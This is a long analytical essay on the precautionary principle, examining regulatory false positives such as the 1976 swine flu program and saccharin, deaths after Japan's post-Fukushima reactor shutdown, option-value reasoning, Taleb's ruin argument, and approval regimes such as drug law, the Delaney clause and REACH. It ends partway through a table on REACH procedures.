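President Ford agreed to the swine flu vaccination plan on March 24. The manufacturers later refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for its side effects. Vaccination began in the fall and reached 40 to 45 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease had struck between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials stopped the program on December 16, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review of vaccine controversies, gives an excess of one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would come to about 450 cases. It adds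 that subsequent studies disagreed, and that some found no proven link.

The federal health department spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation. Including legal and administrative costs, the lawsuits probably cost as much as the department's campaign. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modeling study of similar decisions, also mentions a loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

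The program was unnecessary, but the decision to make the vaccine in the spring is easy to defend, because waiting would have ruled out using it. It is harder to defend injecting healthy people in the fall, when nobody had found a new case for eight months. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study on monkeys had also suggested that the disease was mild. The CDC reconsidered the program after the vaccine trials but went ahead.

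The people responsible still had a serious argument, that if a pandemic had started while the vaccine sat in warehouses, many would have died before it reached them. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin is "worthy of serious question and debate", though they think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The lone committee member could also have called his position precautionary, since he wanted to protect people from a vaccine that nobody had yet given to tens of millions.

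### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

In 1977 the United States decided to require a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. The label was a mild measure, since a provision of American law called the Delaney clause generally forbids food additives that cause cancer in animals. Researchers later found that saccharin causes the cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans, and the government dropped the requirement. Hansen and Tickner regard the warning as unnecessary but not unjustified, since nobody in 1977 could have known that rats were a special case. That seems right, because it is reasonable to suspect that a chemical that causes cancer in one mammal may cause it in another.

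Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the WHO concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices two years later.

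The withdrawal was reasonable on the evidence of 1968. The long delay afterwards is harder to judge. Hansen and Tickner say that the WHO and others had endorsed the technology before 1981, which suggests that the FDA could have moved sooner. But when the agency reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies, it found only five that met modern standards and could support safety by themselves. The delay had some cost. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. However, food companies could also reduce contamination through better hygiene, and consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food.

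Southern corn leaf blight devastated the American corn crop in 1970. Expecting it to return, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more corn planted. The blight did return but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. This case's place on the list is doubtful, because the danger was real and the department was right that the disease would come back. The extra planting was unnecessary only in the sense that insurance is unnecessary for a house that doesn't burn down, and buying such insurance is not a false positive. Nothing in the record suggests that the planting was unjustified.

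None of the four measures was clearly unjustified when officials first acted. Only two, those on saccharin and food irradiation, restricted a product. The other two were government programs against a disease, and the swine flu program exposed people to a new risk instead of keeping one away from them.

### Is the fear of false positives misplaced?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that such errors are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their strongest evidence is that about a third of the 88 supposed false positives that critics had collected over decades turned out to be real dangers.

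They also suspect that many of the mistaken allegations were deliberate, citing leaked documents and other evidence that companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to deny any risk from their products. David Gee's *More or less precaution?* (European Environment Agency, 2013) gives the examples of the makers of leaded gasoline, who had a near monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s, and the tobacco, asbestos and beryllium industries, which manufactured doubt about evidence against their own products. This is a good reason to check any allegation that comes from an interested party. It also means some of the 32 unsettled cases may be real dangers that look doubtful only because a manufacturer paid to create doubt. But a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true, so this history cannot show that a particular allegation is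 wrong.

The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, so they leave out measures that nobody complained about. Many of those were necessary, and some probably were not. The count of four out of 88 therefore measures how reliable the critics were and does not support the broader conclusion. Finding the share of measures that prove unnecessary would require listing an agency's measures over some period and following each one up.

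The comparison with false negatives has a similar flaw. Gee counts five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes. Most of the rest are warnings that governments ignored, but the editors had set out to collect such cases. The count therefore doesn't measure how often governments ignore a real danger compared with how often they restrict something harmless.

The number of false positives could range from 4, if all 32 unsettled cases prove dangerous, to as many as 36, or 41 percent of the list, if all prove harmless. The higher figure is an upper limit because some of the unsettled cases, such as the supposed link between nightlights and leukemia, probably never led to any regulation. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner did settle, 28 were real risks and 4 were false positives, a rate of one in eight.

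The way the researchers sorted the cases is also disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, accuses them of labeling highly uncertain risks as "real". He says, for example, that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. With criteria like these, even a nonexistent risk could pass as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently but remained confident that genuine false positives were rare.

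Cox's complaint is partly justified, because the standard for declaring that a risk was not real was stricter in practice than on paper. The standard on paper was 67 percent confidence, which leaves a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Most reviews of mobile phones had concluded that they were probably not a health hazard in the first ten years of use, but Hansen and Tickner left the case open because there was too little evidence about longer use. Such caution is sensible for a possible cause of cancer, but it makes a short list of false positives almost inevitable, since scientists rarely certify that something is harmless. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic".

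The sorting was also inconsistent. Hansen and Tickner decided that nuclear power was not a false positive, partly because its defenders had overlooked radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity, although a high price is not a danger to health. Irradiating food may also have risks that its defenders overlook, such as harm to workers, but Hansen and Tickner considered only consumers' health and counted it as a false positive. If they had treated irradiation like nuclear power, they would have found three false positives instead of four. They might have found more than four if they had considered only the cancers that critics of hair dyes had in mind, as they considered only consumers' health for irradiation.

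### Why false positives are hard to see

A ban can remove the evidence needed to judge it. Once the fence treatment was banned, for example, biologists could no longer survey its effect on frogs. A ban also leaves the manufacturer little reason to pay for more tests. A mistaken ban can therefore stay in force indefinitely as an unsettled case, whereas if a dangerous product stays on sale, researchers can keep studying its users until the harm becomes apparent.

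The sweeteners saccharin and cyclamate illustrate the difference. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label, became one of the most thoroughly tested substances, and was eventually cleared. The FDA banned cyclamate around 1970, and Hansen and Tickner list its case as unsettled. The comparison is imperfect because cyclamate remained legal in many other countries, where researchers could still study it. But none of the four confirmed false positives was a complete ban. This is what one would expect if bans make it harder to discover that they were unnecessary, though four cases are too few to prove it.

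Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". Two of their four cases support them, since the mistake was clear after one flu season in one case and one harvest in the other. The food irradiation case does not support them, because thirteen years passed between the FDA's withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon and the WHO's review, even though scientists could keep testing irradiated food.

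They also point out that the mistakes had benefits. The swine flu program, which vaccinated 40 million people, led to a national disease monitoring system and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. These benefits are real, but a government can pay for disease monitoring without a mass vaccination program.

The authors' explanation for finding so few cases raises a further difficulty. They say that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false positives, that courts and cost-benefit requirements slow them down, and that agencies fear accusations of hysteria. An agency like that will seldom restrict anything harmless. Critics of the precautionary principle, however, worry about what would happen if agencies acted on weaker evidence. The imaginary agency in the previous section made 5 needless restrictions under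 a strict standard of evidence and 18 under a looser one, with the same products and tests. Nobody could have predicted the number of false positives under the looser standard from the low number under the strict one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2013. *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner 2023), a talk for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, compares regulatory errors to diagnostic test errors and still cites the 2007 study.

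### Electricity prices and deaths after Fukushima

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive excluded countervailing risks from their count. This is logical, because a measure against a real danger is not a false positive even if it creates a worse danger. But people who fear excessive precaution usually have such measures in mind too, and some of these measures have done great harm.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) investigates whether people died because they heated their homes less.

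The researchers used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 percent of its population. Each region had only one electricity company, and the government had to approve its prices, so the increases reflected the cost of supply, not demand. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had got 3 percent. They could therefore test whether cold weather became deadlier where prices had risen most.

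The analysis had three steps:

- A 10 percent increase in price reduced electricity use by about 3 percent, with a delay of up to two months while people received their bills.
- An additional day below 0°C raised the death rate by about 0.7 percent compared with a mild day, mainly through cardiovascular disease.
- Higher electricity prices made the effect of freezing weather on deaths larger.

Neidell and colleagues calculated that the price increases caused about 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan had the same weather and responded the same way, the national total would be over 4,500. By comparison, a newspaper survey attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant, and another study projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

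These figures are less certain than they look. The effect of prices on deaths was statistically significant only below 0°C, although deaths also rose between 0°C and 4°C. The researchers had no data on each city's electricity use, so they inferred it from household spending. They also appear to have attributed the entire price increase to the shutdown. Prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, at a time when oil was expensive. If prices elsewhere would have risen that much anyway, the shutdown caused perhaps a third to a half fewer deaths than they estimated. However, they did not count deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuels produced, which would raise the total.

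Comparing the shutdown with the accident is also the wrong way to judge the decision, because closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. The deaths it caused should be weighed against the deaths those accidents would have caused. On the researchers' figures, Fukushima accounts for 1,362 deaths, nearly all of them from the evacuation, which was itself a protective measure. The shutdown caused an estimated 4,500 deaths, so it would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many lives. If it caused half as many deaths, it would still have had to prevent between one and two. Only a much deadlier accident, or a high chance of one, would change the result.

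The paper later appeared in a journal under a more cautious title, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). Its abstract keeps the finding that higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather, but omits the comparison with the number of deaths from the accident.

Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power has had similar effects. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that the policy costs society €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. However, neither country's shutdown would count as a false positive, regardless of how many deaths it caused, because reactor accidents are a real danger.

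## Why irreversible harm justifies more unnecessary precaution

It made sense to manufacture swine flu vaccine in the spring of 1976, when nobody knew whether a pandemic was coming, because the government could throw away vaccine it didn't need but could not quickly produce vaccine it had failed to order. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the same reasoning to nature, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result that year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes the case Arrow and Fisher considered. An authority must either keep a virgin redwood forest for hikers or open it to clear-cutting, before it knows which use will prove more valuable. It can still log the forest later if it waits, but it cannot undo the logging if it learns that the forest was worth more intact.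 The authority should therefore reduce its estimate of the benefits of logging to account for the option it would lose.

### A frog species at risk

Suppose the wood preservative would bring in $10 million in each of two five-year periods. There is also a 10 percent chance that the first runoff would wipe out a species of frog found in only one river, a permanent loss that the regulator values at $150 million. In millions of dollars, allowing sales now is worth

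20 − (0.1 × 150) = 5

A regulator who thought the only choices were now and never would allow the preservative. But she could also keep it off the market for five years while biologists find out whether it harms the frogs. If it is safe, the company sells it in the second period and earns 10. If it is dangerous, the company never sells it and the frogs survive. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

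Waiting is the better choice, even though nine times in ten the frogs were never in danger and the company loses $10 million for nothing. The calculation uses only averages, so even a regulator with no unusual fear of risk would reach this conclusion.

The answer depends on two assumptions, that the biologists will learn the truth and that nobody can undo the harm. The table changes one of them at a time:

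| | Value of selling now | Value of waiting | Chance of danger above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists learn the truth, harm is permanent | 5 | 9 | 7% |
| Biologists learn nothing | 5 | 0 | 13% |
| Company can stop the harm after one period, at a loss of 15 | 17.5 | 9 | 67% |

If the biologists learn nothing, the regulator faces the same 10 percent risk five years later with only one period of sales left. Permission would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she would refuse it, and the delay would become a ban worth 0. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which in this example is 9, the full value of waiting.

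In the last row, the preservative only stops the frogs from breeding, and the company can withdraw it after five years and restock the river for $15 million. Selling now earns a certain $10 million, with a 90 percent chance of earning another $10 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $15 million, so its expected value is $17.5 million.

The last column of the table applies the threshold formula to a delay. When the harm is permanent, an unnecessary delay costs 10 and a wrong permission costs 130 (the 150 less the 20 earned from sales), so waiting is right if the chance of danger is above 10/140, or 7 percent. At that threshold, 93 percent of delays would be unnecessary. When the company can stop the harm, the threshold is 67 percent, and 33 percent of delays at that threshold would be unnecessary.

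Real studies are seldom conclusive. Suppose the biologists have only the weak toxicity test described earlier. Even after a clean result, the chance of danger would be 7.6 percent, which is too high to justify permitting the preservative for the one remaining period. The regulator would therefore refuse it whatever the test showed, and waiting for the result would be worth nothing. Waiting would be better than allowing sales now only if the test detected at least about 75 percent of dangerous chemicals, rather than 30 percent, with the same rate of false alarms.

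Researchers must also be able to gather the evidence while the preservative is off the market. If a complete ban would prevent this, a trial on one isolated pond would be better than either a ban or free sale.

### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle gives regulators no guidance, but he accepts two narrower ones in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

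His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006):

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. A one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad on average as 1,000 certain deaths, but it is easier to ignore.
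- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future.
- Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

The first two reasons only justify counting large or distant losses in full, so they would not lead a regulator to restrict anything that a correct calculation would permit. Only the third could, because it applies when she lacks the probabilities needed to do the calculation. The catastrophic-harm principle, unlike the irreversible-harm principle, does not depend on learning more about a danger, so it could also support a precaution against one that no study will ever confirm or rule out.

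"Irreversible" needs a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Sunstein points out that because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in some sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis. Permanence alone does not justify precaution either, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. People often use the word to mean only that a harm is serious. This is partly true of the frog example, where the permanent harm costs 150 and the stoppable one 15.

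Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two more specific ideas in mind, option value and incommensurability. Richard Posner, for instance, used the idea of option value when he argued that even shallow cuts in greenhouse gas emissions buy an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Incommensurability is the idea that some things are valuable in a way that money does not capture. Someone who mourns an extinct species of tiger does not think of the loss as a large sum of money, and would not feel compensated by an equally valuable beach.

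Only the first idea supports a definite amount of extra precaution. Sunstein says the second requires a certain way of thinking but does not point to any particular policy. The second idea does cast doubt on the $150 million figure in the frog example and on any formula that needs such a figure. But a regulator who refuses to put a price on the frogs still has to decide how many years of sales the company should give up for a 10 percent chance of saving them.

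### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a strong version of the principle on ruin, their term for losses that leave nobody able to learn from them. A gambler who loses his whole fortune has nothing left to bet, and an extinct species can't recover. They argue that if an action may cause severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who propose it should carry the burden of proof.

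Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin accumulate when a society takes them repeatedly. If a society takes a 1 percent risk of ruin 100 times, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent. The probability of ruin is therefore 63 percent, although each risk may have seemed reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in 10,000, which a society would have to take 10,000 times to reach the same 63 percent. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability approaches 1, so they conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

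Some advocates of precaution argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small risk of ruin. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply.

Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for dangers that can spread through a whole system. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but it is local, so they would weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these plants can crossbreed with wild ones and nearly everyone eats corn. They argue that in traditional breeding, a harmful variety dies out locally before it can spread everywhere. They don't apply the principle to vaccination.

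The arithmetic showing that repeated risks eventually lead to ruin is correct, but it assumes that the risk never shrinks. If a society takes a 1 percent risk, then one of 0.5 percent, then one of 0.25 percent, and keeps halving it, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 percent. The size of each risk also matters. Someone who took a one in a trillion risk every day for a thousand years would have less than one chance in a million of ruin. The argument is therefore a good reason not to keep taking 1 percent risks with civilization, but it can't show that any particular crop carries such a risk.

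The claim about infinite harm is weaker. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2015) pointed out that if the universe will only ever contain a finite amount of well-being, ruin prevents further gains but does not cause an infinite loss. The harm would be enormous, but a regulator could still weigh it against other things. Treating the harm as infinite also brings back the paralysis that Sunstein described.

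Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But if a regulator may ignore a small enough probability of ruin, she needs biologists to help her find out whether the risk from a modified crop is that small. Taleb and colleagues play down the biologists' role by saying that nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. That is true of a perfect wheel, but the odds on a real one depend on whether it is crooked, which a carpenter might notice.

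In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post about an earlier draft of Taleb and colleagues' paper, the neurologist Steven Novella says he would go ahead with a physics experiment that might provide cheap, clean fusion power but had a one in a trillion chance of destroying the earth. He also denies that the risks from modified crops add up. Taleb and colleagues observe that a fall from ten meters does far more than ten times the damage of a fall from one meter. Novella replies that introducing a new crop is like falling one foot, and that a hundred such falls don't amount to a fall of a hundred feet. He considers invasive species much riskier than modified crops, and says that even when they devastate an ecosystem, a new balance eventually develops. He adds that growing food in other ways also takes land, fertilizer and pesticides.

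Two parts of the ruin argument survive these criticisms. The first is that some risks are correlated. Gelman accepts this, though he distrusts appeals to the burden of proof and to near-certainty, which remind him of a bet with only one side. Car crashes kill people one at a time, whereas a global war could kill a large part of humanity at once, and an assessment based only on each person's chance of dying misses the difference. The second is that uncertainty about climate models doesn't justify doing less about climate change, though people who doubt the models often conclude that it does. If the models are unreliable, the outcome could be much worse than they predict as well as much better, and the better outcomes can't make up for one from which nobody recovers.

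### When the precaution is irreversible too

The option-value argument favors whichever choice people can still change later, and sometimes that choice is to go ahead. In the frog example, waiting is better by only 4, so if the delay causes a permanent loss of more than 4, the regulator should allow sales immediately.

Deaths are the clearest example of such a loss. A regulator who holds back a working drug for two years can approve it later, but she can't bring back the patients who died in the meantime. Skills can also be lost. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company's chemists will take other jobs during the five years and that nobody will ever make the preservative. The value of waiting then falls from 9 to 4.5, slightly less than the 5 from selling now.

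Money spent on a precaution can also be impossible to recover. In a text on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A government that makes power companies replace their coal plants cannot undo the spending if it later learns that the climate is less sensitive than it feared. Some economists therefore think that uncertainty is a reason to invest less in cutting emissions for now, the opposite of Posner's conclusion. Sunstein writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". But in 2008 he thought that the permanent losses from climate change justified the permanent costs of larger cuts in emissions.

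The slogan "wait and learn" can therefore support either side. For the preservative, it means keeping the product off the market during the research, while in the debate over climate change it has usually meant letting emissions continue in the meantime.

### When the prospect of learning favors going ahead

Expecting better evidence isn't always a reason for more restraint now, even when the harm is hard to reverse. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that use a possibly toxic substance over two periods. The damage depends on the total amount that builds up, as it does with carbon dioxide. One society will receive a scientific report on the toxicity before the second period, while the other will learn nothing new. Gollier and colleagues ask whether the society that expects the report should use less of the substance in the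 first period.

Expecting the report has two opposing effects on how much a society uses now. The society can adjust its later use to the news, so on average it will be better off in the second period. This gives it less reason to sacrifice for the future, so it can use more now. But its later use will also depend heavily on whether the news is good or bad, and that added uncertainty gives a careful society a reason to use less now.

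People's attitudes to risk determine which effect is stronger. Economists treat well-being as a function *v* of consumption. They measure risk aversion by −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the desire to save against an uncertain future, by −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information leads to more restraint now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

In a common form of the function, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *c* raised to the power −γ, where a higher γ means more aversion to risk. Risk aversion is then γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be less than 1. This means that when someone's income doubles, an extra dollar must lose less than half its value to them. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

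In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduced the best level of first-period use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the substance from the environment faster than it decayed. With γ = 2 and no such limit on removal, better information raised the best level of early use. Adding the limit had the opposite effect, and the net result depended on how much people would learn.

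Other economists had already found cases where irreversibility favors less precaution. Gollier and colleagues report that Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997, with a standard model of global warming, that irreversibility can sometimes call for higher emissions now. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a society that builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is low cannot immediately get rid of the equipment. This gives it a reason to start with fewer controls.

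The frog example is simpler because the regulator either allows the preservative or doesn't, and the first runoff does all the damage. A society that emits carbon dioxide can cut emissions a little now and a lot later. Hanemann (1989) likewise found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can choose how much land to develop. Gollier and Treich say in a book chapter that the rule "more uncertainty, so more flexibility" has a weak economic basis once these other effects are included.

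These results show that a regulator can't assume that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for precaution, especially when the harm builds up gradually and people can reduce it in stages. They don't show that governments should delay cutting emissions, because the damage already expected may justify large cuts whether or not better evidence will arrive.

### Catastrophes with almost no evidence

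The threat of human extinction creates the most extreme of Page's "zero-infinity" dilemmas. Suppose someone claims that a new blue paint has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight deaths on average, perhaps enough to ban a paint that people could easily replace. But nobody has calculated that probability, and the same person could have said one in a million or made the claim about green paint.

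The minimum plausibility condition is meant to exclude such claims. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) quotes UNESCO's version of the principle, which covers harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". A standard like this requires a known mechanism, a worrying experiment or a similar past case, so it can exclude the paint without excluding a well-supported danger that has a low probability.

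Taleb and colleagues discuss the objection that their reasoning would require people to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They reply that the monster could only harm people at Loch Ness, so there would be no risk of ruin. That reply would not work for a monster that could destroy the world, so they too need a standard for how plausible a threat must be before it justifies precaution.

Option value provides a further check, because waiting is worthwhile only if there is something to find out. Researchers can test a claim that a chemical disrupts a frog hormone, and the result can clear the chemical. They have no such way to test the story about the paint, so they would learn nothing by waiting five years. This check should not be the only one, however, since some real dangers are also hard to study in advance.

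### From a temporary stop to a presumption of danger

Option value can justify keeping the preservative off the market while biologists study it, even if they will probably find it safe. In that example, all the value of waiting comes from the 90 percent chance that the regulator will lift the restriction. The argument therefore supports a temporary restriction, with research that could settle the question and a date for reconsidering it, much like the provisional measures in some laws.

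A full reversal of the burden of proof goes further. Suppose the company could sell the preservative for three periods, and the regulator uses the first for a study that proves inconclusive. Two periods of sales remain, so selling is worth 5, as in the original example, and a permanent ban is worth 0. Another delay makes sense if a second study is likely to settle the question. If no study is likely to settle it, the regulator should allow the preservative, but a full reversal would require her to keep refusing it.

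A permanent ban can still be right. If the loss of the frogs were worth $300 million instead of $150 million, selling for two periods would bring $20 million in benefits and an expected loss of $30 million, and the regulator should refuse even if nobody could ever learn more. But that decision depends on an estimate of this product's danger and benefits, so it doesn't justify presuming every untested product dangerous until its maker proves otherwise.

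Such a presumption needs a further premise. Taleb and colleagues supply one, that ruin is infinitely bad, but it covers only global catastrophes and has the problems already described. A more widely applicable premise is that nobody may expose other people to a serious danger without their consent, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar attribute this view to Petrenko and McArthur (2011). On this view, a person may play Russian roulette with his own life but not with someone else's, however small the chance of a death and however large the prize. If this is right, a company that wants to put a chemical in other people's drinking water has to justify doing so, and lasting doubt about the chemical counts against the company.

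The consent premise would account for the fairness concern that the threshold formula leaves out, but taken literally it forbids too much. Anyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without their consent. Petrenko and McArthur limit the rule to harms large enough to deprive people of what they are morally entitled to, but being killed by a car is surely such a harm. Precaution can also harm people who never agreed to it. Critics cited by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar warn that banning pesticides in poor countries may spread malaria.

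Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar defend a more moderate version. They concede that good decision-makers don't always put safety before gains, and they treat precaution as a political obligation, not a moral one. Societies want to avoid imposing risks on people without their consent, but they also have other goals, and the obligation holds unless it conflicts with another political obligation. This allows for driving and malaria control. It also makes the presumption of danger weaker than a full reversal of the burden of proof, because a strong enough public need could justify an activity whose safety is still in doubt.

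The premise is most convincing in cases like the river, where the company earns the money and the people downstream gain nothing and can't easily avoid the water. It is much less convincing for a cancer drug, since a patient who knows the risks can decide to take them. But she can't know the risks unless someone has tested the drug, so even here consent is a reason to make the manufacturer produce the evidence.

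## Approval regimes in which the producer must show safety

Drug law requires the manufacturer to produce evidence of safety and refuses approval if the evidence is inconclusive. Most products are regulated less strictly. Except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, European consumers who think a product is dangerous usually have to demonstrate the danger themselves, according to the EU's official summary of the European Commission's 2000 Communication on precaution. The Commission thought authorities might sometimes ask other producers to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

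### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Doctors then give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose, and then to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. The last and largest trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients. The company pays for all the testing, and FDA staff examine the results.

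If the results don't show that the drug is safe for the use on its label, the FDA has to refuse it, even if nothing shows that it is dangerous. This is a full reversal, and companies can meet it because "safe" has a limited meaning. The company has to prove something about a particular dose for a particular disease, and the agency weighs the harm against the benefit. A cancer drug that damages the heart of one patient in fifty may pass if it saves many more, but it would fail as a headache remedy. (How strict the trials should be for each disease is the question that Isakov and colleagues tried to answer.)

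Much about a drug remains unproved when it goes on sale. Few trials last long enough to reveal harm that takes ten years to appear, and trials often leave out pregnant women and very frail patients. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American free-market think tank AEI, explains that monitoring continues after approval because nobody can anticipate all of a drug's consequences. American doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for diseases it was never tested on, and accelerated approval lets some drugs onto the market before the proof is complete.

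The burden of proof also changes at approval. To force an approved drug off the market, the FDA has to present new evidence against it. The manufacturer therefore has the heavier burden while a few thousand people have taken the drug, and the FDA takes over part of that burden when millions start taking it.

### The Delaney clause

American law has also required companies since 1958 to show that a new food additive is safe for its intended use. Congress passed the Delaney clause, which later threatened saccharin, in the same year. Under the clause, an additive that causes cancer in people or animals at any dose does not count as safe, even if the company shows that the risk is tiny or the benefit large.

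This zero-risk standard was easier to meet when chemists could not detect traces of a carcinogen. In the 1950s they typically measured residues in parts per million. Within a few decades they could measure parts per billion or less, so they could find carcinogens in foods that had previously tested clean, even though the foods had not changed.

The Delaney clause, which banned food additives found to cause cancer, caused the most trouble with pesticides. A residue in processed food counted as an additive if it was more concentrated than the law allowed on the raw crop, so the same pesticide could be legal on a tomato and illegal in ketchup. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt residues that posed a negligible cancer risk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause did not allow this. By then the National Research Council had described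 what it called the Delaney paradox, in which the clause kept out new pesticides with a very small cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones that regulators had approved before anyone tested them properly.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to a residue, a standard that allows for the doubt that remains after any set of studies. It also reviews each pesticide every 15 years. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes one such review, of a chemical that stops mung bean sprouts from growing long roots. The EPA found no risks of concern and asked only that the label state more clearly that the product is for indoor use.

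The Delaney clause still covers other additives and food colorings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a dye that causes thyroid tumors in male rats at high doses. The agency explained that the hormonal mechanism behind the tumors does not occur in humans, but the clause required the withdrawal anyway. Officials knew this before they acted, whereas they learned that the mechanism behind saccharin's tumors in rats does not occur in humans only after they had acted against it.

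### REACH

The EU's main law on industrial chemicals is called REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. The first article of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm, and bases the law on the precautionary principle. That sounds like a full reversal, but the procedures in the rest of the law divide the burden differently:

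| Procedure | Who supplies the evidence | What has to be shown | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Company | Required data on hazards and, for larger volumes, a safety assessment | On sale |
| Restriction | Authorities, partly from companies' data | An unacceptable risk | On sale |
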